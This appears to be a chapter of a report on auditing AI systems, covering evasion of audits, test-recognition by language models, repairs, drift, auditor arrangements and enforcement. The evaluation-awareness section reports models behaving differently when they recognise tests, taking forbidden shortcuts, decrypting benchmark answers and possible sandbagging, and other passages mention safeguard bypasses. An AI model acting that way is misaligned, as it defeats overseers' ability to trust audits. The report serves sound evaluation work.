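The roughly fourfold increase in the number of changes overstates how well the protocol works. The large set was twice the size of the audit set, so hiding the same gap takes twice as many changes, but they make up the same share of the answers and are no easier to detect. Detection improves because the company can't reach its target chance of passing and, in these calculations, closes the whole gap instead of half. For the Twitter posts, where the gap was under 1 point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the set, the auditor would almost never notice the changes.

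These detection rates are calculations, and no real company has tried to beat the protocol. Godinot and colleagues call it a proof of concept. One weakness is that the company knows the large set and could label all of it with a fairer model than the one it uses for customers, and the auditor could detect this only through the secret questions.

### What other defences need from the company

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank could use one to prove that a single fixed model produced all its reported decisions, while keeping the model's weights secret. If the proof covers only the audit, the bank could still use another model for customers. In 2025 Franzese and colleagues introduced a certificate of fairness that covers the data a model receives in use, which makes this substitution much harder.

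Secure hardware runs a program in a sealed part of a chip and can sign a statement identifying that program. An auditor can compare that statement with the model the bank says it uses.

| Defence | What the company has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced testing | Nothing | The company may recognise the testers |
| Hidden questions (R²esPIR) | Label a large set and run the retrieval software | The company can falsify the whole set |
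| Zero-knowledge proof | Run the proof software on its own model | It can take a lot of computing |
| Secure hardware | Run the model on suitable chips | The auditor has to trust the chip's maker |

Unannounced testing requires the least cooperation from the company, but it is hard to do for loans. Each tester needs a plausible identity and credit history, and several hundred similar applications in a week would stand out. Unannounced testing works better for the chatbot because anyone can question it.

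A regulator with legal powers can impose any of these methods. A banking supervisor can also check a bank's answers with real applicants, since each of them received a decision. For example, it could choose 400 past applicants, ask the bank what it decided for each, and write to 40 of them to confirm. Those 40 would serve as secret questions, because the bank couldn't know in advance whom the supervisor would contact. If the supervisor also has access to the model's raw scores or hidden layers, it can look there for signs of falsified answers.

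### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes detect from the wording or setting that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness", and it can distort an audit even if the company is honest. The problem does not arise with a loan model that gives the same score to the same application whoever submits it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which records came from tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. All the models found the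 real-use records written by Anthropic's Claude models more natural than the others, so the real-use records were not a neutral sample. The researchers corrected for part of this effect.

Several Chinese models, like American ones, can detect safety tests, according to findings by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, that Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also looked inside six open models and found a signal of this ability in each. In the one family whose training stages were public, the paper traced the signal back to the base model, before any fine-tuning, so it can't be only a product of safety training.

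An auditor can't rely on a model to disclose that it has recognized a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that evaluation awareness becomes harder to detect as models become more capable.

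### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites 2025 work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests when observed and when unobserved. But several models in use today are much newer, and some recent results are less reassuring.

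*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a small experiment on a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line added, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used one task.

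In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test made a large difference, and giving the correct purpose had the opposite effect to giving a false one.

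The two findings can be reconciled, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence. If a model's behaviour depends on the purpose it infers, it may fail a safety test that it mistakes for a test of skill, and pass another because it correctly infers what the testers want. Neither result is a good guide to how the model will treat customers.

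Developers publish more about how often their models recognise tests than about how this affects the results. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that internal signs of test awareness were linked to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the records from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore have reason to trust the audit less, but they can't tell how much to adjust its results.

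A model can spoil a test of ability too if it recognizes the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which public benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model might also hide what it can do. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK institute's December 2025 report found that models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously.

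### What evaluators do about it

One remedy is to test models on messages from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations with customers, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each and has the new model continue it. Outside auditors rarely have such records, so OpenAI also tried the method with about 100,000 public conversations. It generated new replies from five of its models, graded them for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with its estimates from real use. However, older public conversations may miss current failures because people now use AI differently.

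The bank is better placed than most outsiders to make its tests realistic, because it has its own customers' messages and already took its 400 fee questions from them. Its refund test is more worrying, since an agent might recognise it from the invented customers, who all have round balances and no transactions before last Tuesday. The bank could give them realistic histories and check whether models still recognise the test. Li and colleagues' software runs this check on any test that runs in Inspect, and shows which tests are easiest to recognise.

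Evaluators with white-box access can try to weaken a model's internal signal that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6. Misbehaviour rose moderately when researchers suppressed one such signal, but suppressing others had much less effect, according to a passage from the company's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. This suggests the ordinary audit made the model look somewhat better than it was. O'Brien recommends giving independent evaluators white-box access, partly so they can neutralise a model's awareness of being tested. But suppressing a signal may also alter other parts of the model's behaviour, and a buyer like the bank can't do it to a supplier's closed model.

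*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that, with all these methods, an evaluator who wants to confirm that a test is realistic needs to know how the model behaves in real use, which is what the test was supposed to predict. The bank can partly get round this by starting with a low refund limit. If its agent breaks the refund rules in 2 of 1,000 test cases but in 12 of its first 1,000 real ones, the test was either too easy or too recognisable as a test, and the bank should find out which before it raises the limit.

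Evaluators can also decline to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. A bank that finds such a refusal in its supplier's report should treat the assessment as missing and rely more on its own tests and on limits on what the agent can do.

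## Repairing weaknesses and deciding when to test again

When the income field contained errors of up to 10%, the bank's loan model was right on 81% of loans, short of the 83% the bank required. The shortfall might be due to chance, but the bank decides to repair the model. It first has to find the cause of the fault, because the wrong repair can make the model worse.

### Finding the cause

A fault can lie in the data, the model, the surrounding software or the way people use the system. Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to reproduce the failure and check that the evidence supports the suspected cause. This often means changing one part at a time. If the bank's chatbot quotes an old overdraft fee, a tester can paste the current price list into the model's instructions and ask again. A correct answer suggests that the document search was at fault, while another wrong answer suggests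 a problem with the model or its instructions.

| Location of the fault | Example at the bank | Repair | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Too few loans to self-employed people | Collect more, or give the existing ones more weight | A few unusual loans may have too much influence |
| Model | Small income errors change too many results | Retrain with altered incomes | Lower accuracy on correct incomes |
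| Surrounding software | The form sends yearly income instead of monthly | Correct the form and query implausible values | Delays for some people with high incomes |
| Use | Staff apply the loan score to mortgages | Block that use | Staff need another way to assess mortgages |

Retraining the model would be a poor way to fix the faulty form, because the form would still be wrong and the model would learn from a mixture of monthly and yearly incomes.

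### Retraining on harder data

To make the loan model handle income errors better, the bank copies each of its 40,000 training loans, randomly changes the income in the copy by up to 10%, and keeps the known outcome. It then trains the model on the originals and the copies. This method, called data augmentation, makes the model depend less on small differences in income. It may not help with other errors, such as all applicants overstating their income.

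Owotogbe and colleagues warn that changes to the data can hide a weakness or introduce a new one. For example, if the retrained model gives less weight to income and more to career breaks, it may approve even fewer women. So the bank also has to repeat its fairness test.

Adversarial training is more demanding. It runs the same worst-case search as an adversarial test, but on the training examples, and the model then learns the right answers for the altered versions. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates how much ordinary accuracy models lose as a result. It covers 186 image classifiers and compares all but two of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

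| Photographs and type of change | Classifiers | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy, under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, limit on each colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, limit on each colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

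Only two classifiers beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. The losses are approximate because about half the comparisons use a similar, not identical, design. The classifiers date from 2018 to 2024, and more recent work has reduced the losses without removing the trade-off. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), classifiers got 92% to 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs right, but only 43% to 48% under the strongest changes tested.

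*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Ilyas and colleagues with one explanation, which is that some details help a model classify ordinary pictures, but tiny changes can easily disrupt them. A model trained to ignore those details is harder to fool but has less information to classify pictures with.

### Filters for the chatbot

The bank can't retrain its supplier's language model in this way, but it can add filters. An input filter checks each message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. Filters for harmful content would not stop "the overdraft fee is €10", which is wrong but looks harmless. The bank could catch many such errors with ordinary code that compares the amounts in a reply with the current price list.

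Filters also block harmless messages. In *PGuard* (2026), versions of one filter blocked an average of 3.7% to 5% of ordinary text queries. At those rates, a bank receiving 10,000 fee questions a month would turn away roughly 370 to 500. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that some, including LlamaGuard-2, blocked safe content much more often than they let unsafe content through. Moonshot's judge is a LlamaGuard-2 model, so a poor grade may partly reflect false alarms.

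Good scores on public tests don't guarantee protection against new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters. The one with the best overall score was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suspects that public prompts were in the filter's training data, though the new prompts may also have been harder.

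Protection also varies greatly between suppliers. In December 2025 the UK government reported that safeguards were improving but that every system its AI Security Institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models, and that the two strongest models withstood every attack in the test.

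### The Changi Airport chatbot

AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, has filters on its inputs and outputs. Two firms tested it in Singapore's pilot, according to the AI Verify Foundation. PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 adversarial prompts. An AI model scored the replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

The other firm, Guardrails AI, which also makes software for safeguarding AI applications, simulated about 100 realistic conversations on each topic. It looked for false information, toxic language and needless refusals. Testing for attacks and needless refusals together is sensible, because a stricter filter can block more attacks but also refuse more harmless requests.

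PRISM Eval's part of the pilot had three phases: a baseline test, improvements to the chatbot, and a follow-up test. This is a good order for any repair, but the Foundation's case study gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvements worked or made the chatbot worse in other ways. The firm also examined only the chatbot's replies, not its internal parts, which makes it harder to trace a failure to a filter, the document search or the model.

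PRISM Eval upgraded its platform during the pilot, and its earlier scripts stopped working. If a tester changes the test between the baseline and the follow-up, a better score may not be due to the repair. There was also no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport had to judge the results against its own expectations.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

The AI Verify Foundation recommends, where feasible, using models that give a confidence score and having a fallback for when the score is low. At the bank, a clerk could handle those cases.

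Suppose a loan model is right on 1,700 of 2,000 applications, or 85%. The bank gives a clerk the 200 applications the model is least certain about, and the model would have been right on 110 of those. It is right on 1,590 of the other 1,800, so its reported accuracy rises to 88% although the model hasn't changed. Overall accuracy improves only if the clerk gets more than 110 of the 200 right.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found a similar effect when eight set-ups of the language model GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. Counting only the questions on which all eight agreed raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, though none of its answers changed. The same confidence threshold would have sent 0.9% of one set-up's answers to a human reviewer and 41.0% of another's. The bank should therefore measure how many cases a threshold sends to its clerks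 before deciding how many clerks it needs.

Confidence scores can also fail when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a different paper with a similar title, tested models that interpret satellite images. Setting aside the least certain 10% of cases improved accuracy at first, but the benefit fell to zero as the images became more distorted, because the models made their mistakes with high confidence. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that declining to decide low-confidence cases disproportionately affects small subgroups. At the bank, self-employed applicants might wait longer for a decision.

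The clerk may not correct the model's mistakes either. In an experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2025), banking and HR professionals made lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow advice from a system that was not designed to be fair as from one that was. But in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers who checked court cases against specific requirements with an AI assistant's help caught most of the assistant's mistakes. A clerk who has to check a payslip against the stated income may therefore do better than one who has to say whether a loan looks reasonable.

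The bank can also narrow the permitted use, for example by having staff assess all self-employed applicants. The old model's accuracy on the remaining applicants would be 89%, up from 88% overall, because it was right less often about the self-employed. Narrowing the use is often the quickest repair, but software has to enforce the limit, and the excluded applicants still need a decision.

### The loan model's second test

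The bank tests its retrained model on 2,000 fresh applications with known outcomes. With altered incomes, the model is right on 1,700, or 85%. The 95% interval runs from 83.4% to 86.5%, entirely above the 83% criterion, so the model passes. With the original incomes, it is right on 87%, compared with 88% for the old model in the first test.

The sample had to be larger than 1,000. A score of 850 correct out of 1,000 would also be 85%, but the interval would start at 82.7%, so the result would be inconclusive.

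The applications had to be new because the bank's developers had already used the old ones to find the fault and choose a repair. If they had trained ten equally good versions and kept the one that did best on the old loans, luck alone could have added a point or more to its score. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case of testing on familiar data, in which a widely used filter got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on prompts that were new to it.

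The apparent 1-point loss in ordinary accuracy is uncertain, because the two figures come from different loans and the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points. If 200 of the old test loans had leaked into the training data, the old model's 88% was also too high, and the repair may not have reduced accuracy at all. The bank can get a fairer comparison by running the old model on the new 2,000 applications.

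If the figures are right, the value of the repair depends on how many applicants misstate their income. For every 10% of applicants who do, the old model's accuracy falls by 0.7 points and the new model's by 0.2. The new model is 1 point less accurate when nobody misstates their income, so the two are equally accurate when 20% do. If 60% do, the new model is right on 85.8% of applications and the old model on 83.8%. If only 5% do, the bank would have been better off without the repair.

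### What should trigger a new test

The 85% applies to one version of the model and one group of applicants. The bank should decide in advance which changes require a new test.

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The bank retrains its loan model | Accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy |
| Prompt | The bank tells its chatbot to keep answers short | Fee questions, especially for missing conditions |
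| Tool | The chatbot gains access to the refund system | Permitted and forbidden actions, using the logs |
| Supplier | The chatbot's language model changes | Fee questions, attacks and the model judge |
| Population | The bank starts lending to students | Accuracy and fairness for students |

Owotogbe and colleagues add failures in use, newly discovered attacks and changes to safeguards as reasons for a new assessment. They also recommend assessments at planned intervals, which is sensible because some changes are too gradual to trigger one.

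### Measuring drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the data a system receives, or in the relationship between those data and the right answer. The AI Verify Foundation asks companies to compare live data with training data. It also names two measures for comparing training runs, and both work for live data too.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares two sets of numbers. For every possible value, a program calculates the share of each set at or below that value. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. The bank could use it to compare this month's applicants with last year's.

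| Income up to | Last year | This month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 15% | 22% | 7 points |
| €30,000 | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| €40,000 | 65% | 74% | 9 points |
| €60,000 | 90% | 92% | 2 points |

If no other income gives a larger difference, the statistic is 0.12. For samples of *n* and *m* people from the same population, chance produces a figure above

1.36 × √((n + m) ÷ (n × m))

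only about 5% of the time. With 10,000 applicants last year and 1,000 this month, that limit is 0.045, so the drop in incomes is probably real. With 100,000 in each group, the limit is 0.006, and the test would flag differences too small to matter. A large bank therefore also needs to decide how big a change is worth investigating.

The bank should compare this month's applicants with earlier applicants, rather than with its training data. The training data contain only people the bank approved, so they would differ from this month's applicants even if the mix of applicants had not changed.

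The second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, also works for categories. It multiplies each category's new share *p* by the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ *q*, where *q* is the old share, and adds the results. If the proportion of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 40%, the divergence is

0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.10

This figure doesn't measure how much harm the change does. If the old model stayed right on 89% of employees and 84% of the self-employed, its overall accuracy would fall only from 88% to 87%. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore advise checking an automatic alert before treating it as evidence that a system has become less robust.

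These measures catch some faults very well. When the bank's form switched from monthly to yearly income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for new applications would have jumped almost to 1. But in a recession, more borrowers might default while incomes look the same, and neither measure would change. To detect that, the bank needs data on whether borrowers repay, and missed payments in the first few months of a loan can give an early warning.

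If a system crosses a warning threshold, the AI Verify Foundation suggests pausing it where that is safe and flagging the decisions it made in the meantime. In the faulty form example, the bank would have to review every loan it had approved since the change.

### When the supplier updates the model

The bank knows when it retrains its own loan model, but the supplier of its chatbot's language model may change that model without telling the bank. Yorke's experiment was exposed to this problem because Yorke requested GPT-4o by a general name, or alias, instead of a dated version. The main runs took place in April 2026 and the repeats in September, so Yorke could not separate the effects of different set-ups from changes over time.

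Answers can also vary without an update. When Yorke ran the same set-up five times in September, the answers to an average of 2.8% of the questions differed between any two runs. If the bank's chatbot varied as much, about 11 of its 400 test replies could change between runs. The bank should run the current version several times before it blames an update for a different result.

If the supplier offers dated versions, the bank should choose one and ask for notice before the supplier withdraws it. The bank can then run the old and new versions on the same 400 questions, add some new ones, and examine every reply that has become wrong. The total could stay at 12 errors even if the new version fixes eight and makes eight others. If the new version passes, the bank can release it to a small share of customers first, a method called canary deployment that the AI Verify Foundation includes among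 its safety checks.

Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so this only gives the bank time to prepare. The bank also needs a fallback, such as another supplier's model that it has already tested or a plain page of fees. If the supplier offers neither dated versions nor notice of changes, the bank can ask the chatbot the same short set of questions every day and investigate unusual differences in the answers. It should also date its published error rate and state that the supplier may have changed the model since.

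## Who carries out audits, and whether audit rules work

So far the bank has judged all its own test results. A customer or supervisor may want someone else to check them, and the value of that check depends on who does it and who pays for it.

### Four arrangements

Self-assessment is the cheapest arrangement, and it is what the AI Act expects the bank to do for its loan system. The bank's staff can see every file and know the system better than any outsider. But their managers want to launch the system, and the people who built a model may miss the same faults when checking it as they did when building it.

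A testing firm hired by a bank brings an outside view, but it has a financial reason not to upset the bank. Many of the tests in Singapore's 2025 pilot took 50 to 100 hours, counting both sides' time, or €10,000 to €20,000 at an assumed €200 an hour. If a firm charges €15,000 for a yearly test and hopes to be hired for five years, upsetting the bank with its first verdict puts €60,000 of future work at risk. The firm's reputation also gives it a reason to be strict, but readers of its report often can't tell how strict the test was.

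Accreditation, the formal recognition that an audit or testing firm is competent, helps a bank that can't judge testers for itself, but the firm still has an interest in keeping the bank as a client.

A state body doesn't depend on the bank for business and can often demand access by law. But it may lack specialists and can examine only a few systems. The Dutch audit office, for example, examines three algorithms a year.

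| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Skill | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | None | Everything | Knows the system, may know little about testing | Staff time |
| Firm that the bank chooses and pays | Weakened by the hope of repeat work | What the contract allows | Varies, and the bank may be unable to judge it | Perhaps €10,000 to €20,000 a test |
| Accredited firm | The same, unless somebody else assigns the firm | What the contract allows | Meets an outside body's standard | Probably somewhat more |
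| State body | Strong towards the bank, weaker towards politicians | What the law allows | Often short of specialists | Mainly staff time, if taxpayers fund the audit |

A bank's own staff could run all the tests, an accredited firm could repeat some of them, and the supervisor could occasionally check the firm's work.

### Singapore accredits testing firms

In May 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the AI Verify Foundation runs. According to *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026), it is the first of its kind in Asia. The programme builds on the Foundation's pilot and its successor, which had by then tested 30 applications from 14 sectors.

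On 14 October IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Chee reports that applicants are evaluated on their competence in testing, track record, ability to deliver and financial sustainability. The financial check is useful because a firm that goes bankrupt after the first test can't return to test the repair. But asking for a track record favours firms already in the market, such as Resaro, which had taken part in the pilot.

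None of the criteria Chee lists covers whether a tester is independent of its client. The Foundation offers accredited firms the chance to meet potential customers, so the company under test can still choose its tester. The bank should therefore ask even an accredited tester how much of its income comes from any one client.

Accreditation applies to the firm, not to each test it runs, so an accredited firm can still ask too few questions to rule out a serious fault.

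### The UK's roadmap

The UK government has treated AI auditing partly as industrial policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and vouching for them. These companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thought the figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell, which would require growth of about 30% a year.

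The number of companies is also a poor guide to how many auditors the bank could hire, because firms that independently check other companies' AI make up only a small part of the market. The department planned to bring experts together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards certifying or registering individual professionals. Certifying people has an advantage over accrediting firms, because a firm's best testers can leave soon after it is accredited. The department also planned an £11 million fund for new methods.

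The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. It therefore records that government's plans and doesn't commit the present one, though current ministers have not necessarily abandoned them. A testing firm would be unwise to invest based on the roadmap alone.

### A clearing house for audits

Neither the Singaporean nor the British scheme stops a company from choosing a lenient auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes preventing this by having a federal clearing house assign an accredited auditor to each audit. The clearing house would also set minimum standards for the auditors, and companies that joined would pay fees towards the system.

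Under such a scheme, the bank might pay its €15,000 to the clearing house, which would pick the tester. The tester would have no reason to please the bank, because the bank couldn't replace it next year. The fees would also help new auditing firms get started.

Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with the auditing of listed companies, whose auditors answer to an independent board overseen by the government. Their proposal goes further, since listed companies in the US choose and pay their own auditors.

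Its main weakness is that joining is optional, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out unless its customers or insurers insist on an audit. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so they want Congress to secure a role for those agencies in overseeing private auditors. But a federal clearing house could come under the same pressure, and whoever controlled it would decide which auditors examine which companies.

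### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023, so there is evidence of how such a rule works. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Every year an independent auditor must compare the tool's results by race, gender and combinations of the two. The employer must publish the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no limit on how large the differences between groups may be.

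For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found 18 published audits (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%).

Many of the other employers may be exempt from the law rather than breaking it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the bank's New York office ranks candidates by a software score worth 40%, an interview worth 35% and references worth 25%, the law applies. If the office instead gives the interview 40% and the score 35%, and never uses the score to overrule other conclusions, it can use the same software without an audit.

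Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone their decision. *Null Compliance* gives seven possible reasons an investigator might find nothing, and these reasons have very different implications.

| Why the investigator finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
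| It has decided that its tool is exempt | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly |

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. It was 100% if only the 18 that published audits did, and about 9% if half of the employers did. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, which makes 100% unlikely. But the surveys also count software that only schedules interviews, which the law doesn't cover, so the true rate can't be calculated from them.

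The published results are just as hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported a ratio between groups above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Employers with worse results have good reason not to publish them, because doing so could invite a discrimination case. One continuing breach of Local Law 144 costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. If 30 employers commissioned audits and the 12 with ratios below 0.8 didn't publish them, the public would see only 18 audits, all with ratios of 0.8 or higher.

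Auditors also have limited access. Most employers lease their tools, and the law places its duties on the employer, not the supplier. An auditor hired by the employer usually can't examine the supplier's training data or how the model works.

### What the state found when it checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. This is a weak method because a rejected candidate rarely knows which tool the employer used or whether the law covers it. When *Null Compliance* appeared, its researchers knew of no complaints.

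In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one breach, while the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the city had missed.

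This is better evidence about the city's enforcement than about employers' compliance. The 17 cases are only possible breaches, and some of the companies may have an exemption that outsiders can't see. But a few borderline cases can't explain a gap of 17 to 1. The gap also shows a limit of giving the job to a state body, because legal authority is of little use if officials don't recognise a breach.

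Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper, a law firm, told employers in January 2026 that they might face stricter enforcement. Neither the promise nor the forecast shows that enforcement has changed. The city and the Comptroller could test whether it has by separately checking the same 32 companies, chosen from those not yet checked, and comparing their findings.

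It would help more if the law required every large employer in the city to file a short statement listing its hiring tools, with a reason for each one it considers exempt. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law, and investigators could check the reasons given for exemptions. The US insurance regulators' questionnaire similarly starts with a count of all the insurer's models.

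### The unpublished US tests

The problem in New York is that outsiders can't see who has to be audited. They also can't see what tests the US government runs on advanced AI models.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House finished it in early August, and companies may decline to take part, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date for testing.

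Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the records under freedom of information law and then sued, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. Within two weeks the government had released 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, points out that the first page reveals little more than the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy was still trying to obtain the framework itself.

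Marcus regards the framework as effectively regulation, a way of deciding which models companies may release. Stanciuc describes it as an invitation. Outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate without seeing the text, and a company might find it hard to refuse an invitation from the White House anyway. The secrecy also makes the results useless to buyers. If the supplier of the bank's chatbot announced that its model had passed the federal tests, the bank couldn't find out what passing required.

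### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outside reviewers see far more, but it has also limited what they can publish. In August 2026 it published a report on the risks from its models, in which it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. METR, the non-profit that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, reviewed this part of the report in October.

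In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented it. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

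The summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" leaves out most of this. METR's agreement depends on what the models can't yet do, so it is weak evidence about their successors. Similarly, the bank's auditor might agree that the chatbot is unlikely to pay out money by mistake, because it has no access to the refund system. That conclusion would be correct, but only until the bank gave the chatbot access.

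The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions before publication. This speaks well of Anthropic. But if a company has a veto, the public may never learn about the reviews it blocks, so the published ones may be unusually favourable.

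Anthropic has since given up the veto. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team has six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove information only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

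METR published two more assessments on 5 November, both after extensive access to private data. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

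Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the second of these. METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss, and says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that experts might disagree about. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both pieces, not just the narrow categories it announced in October.

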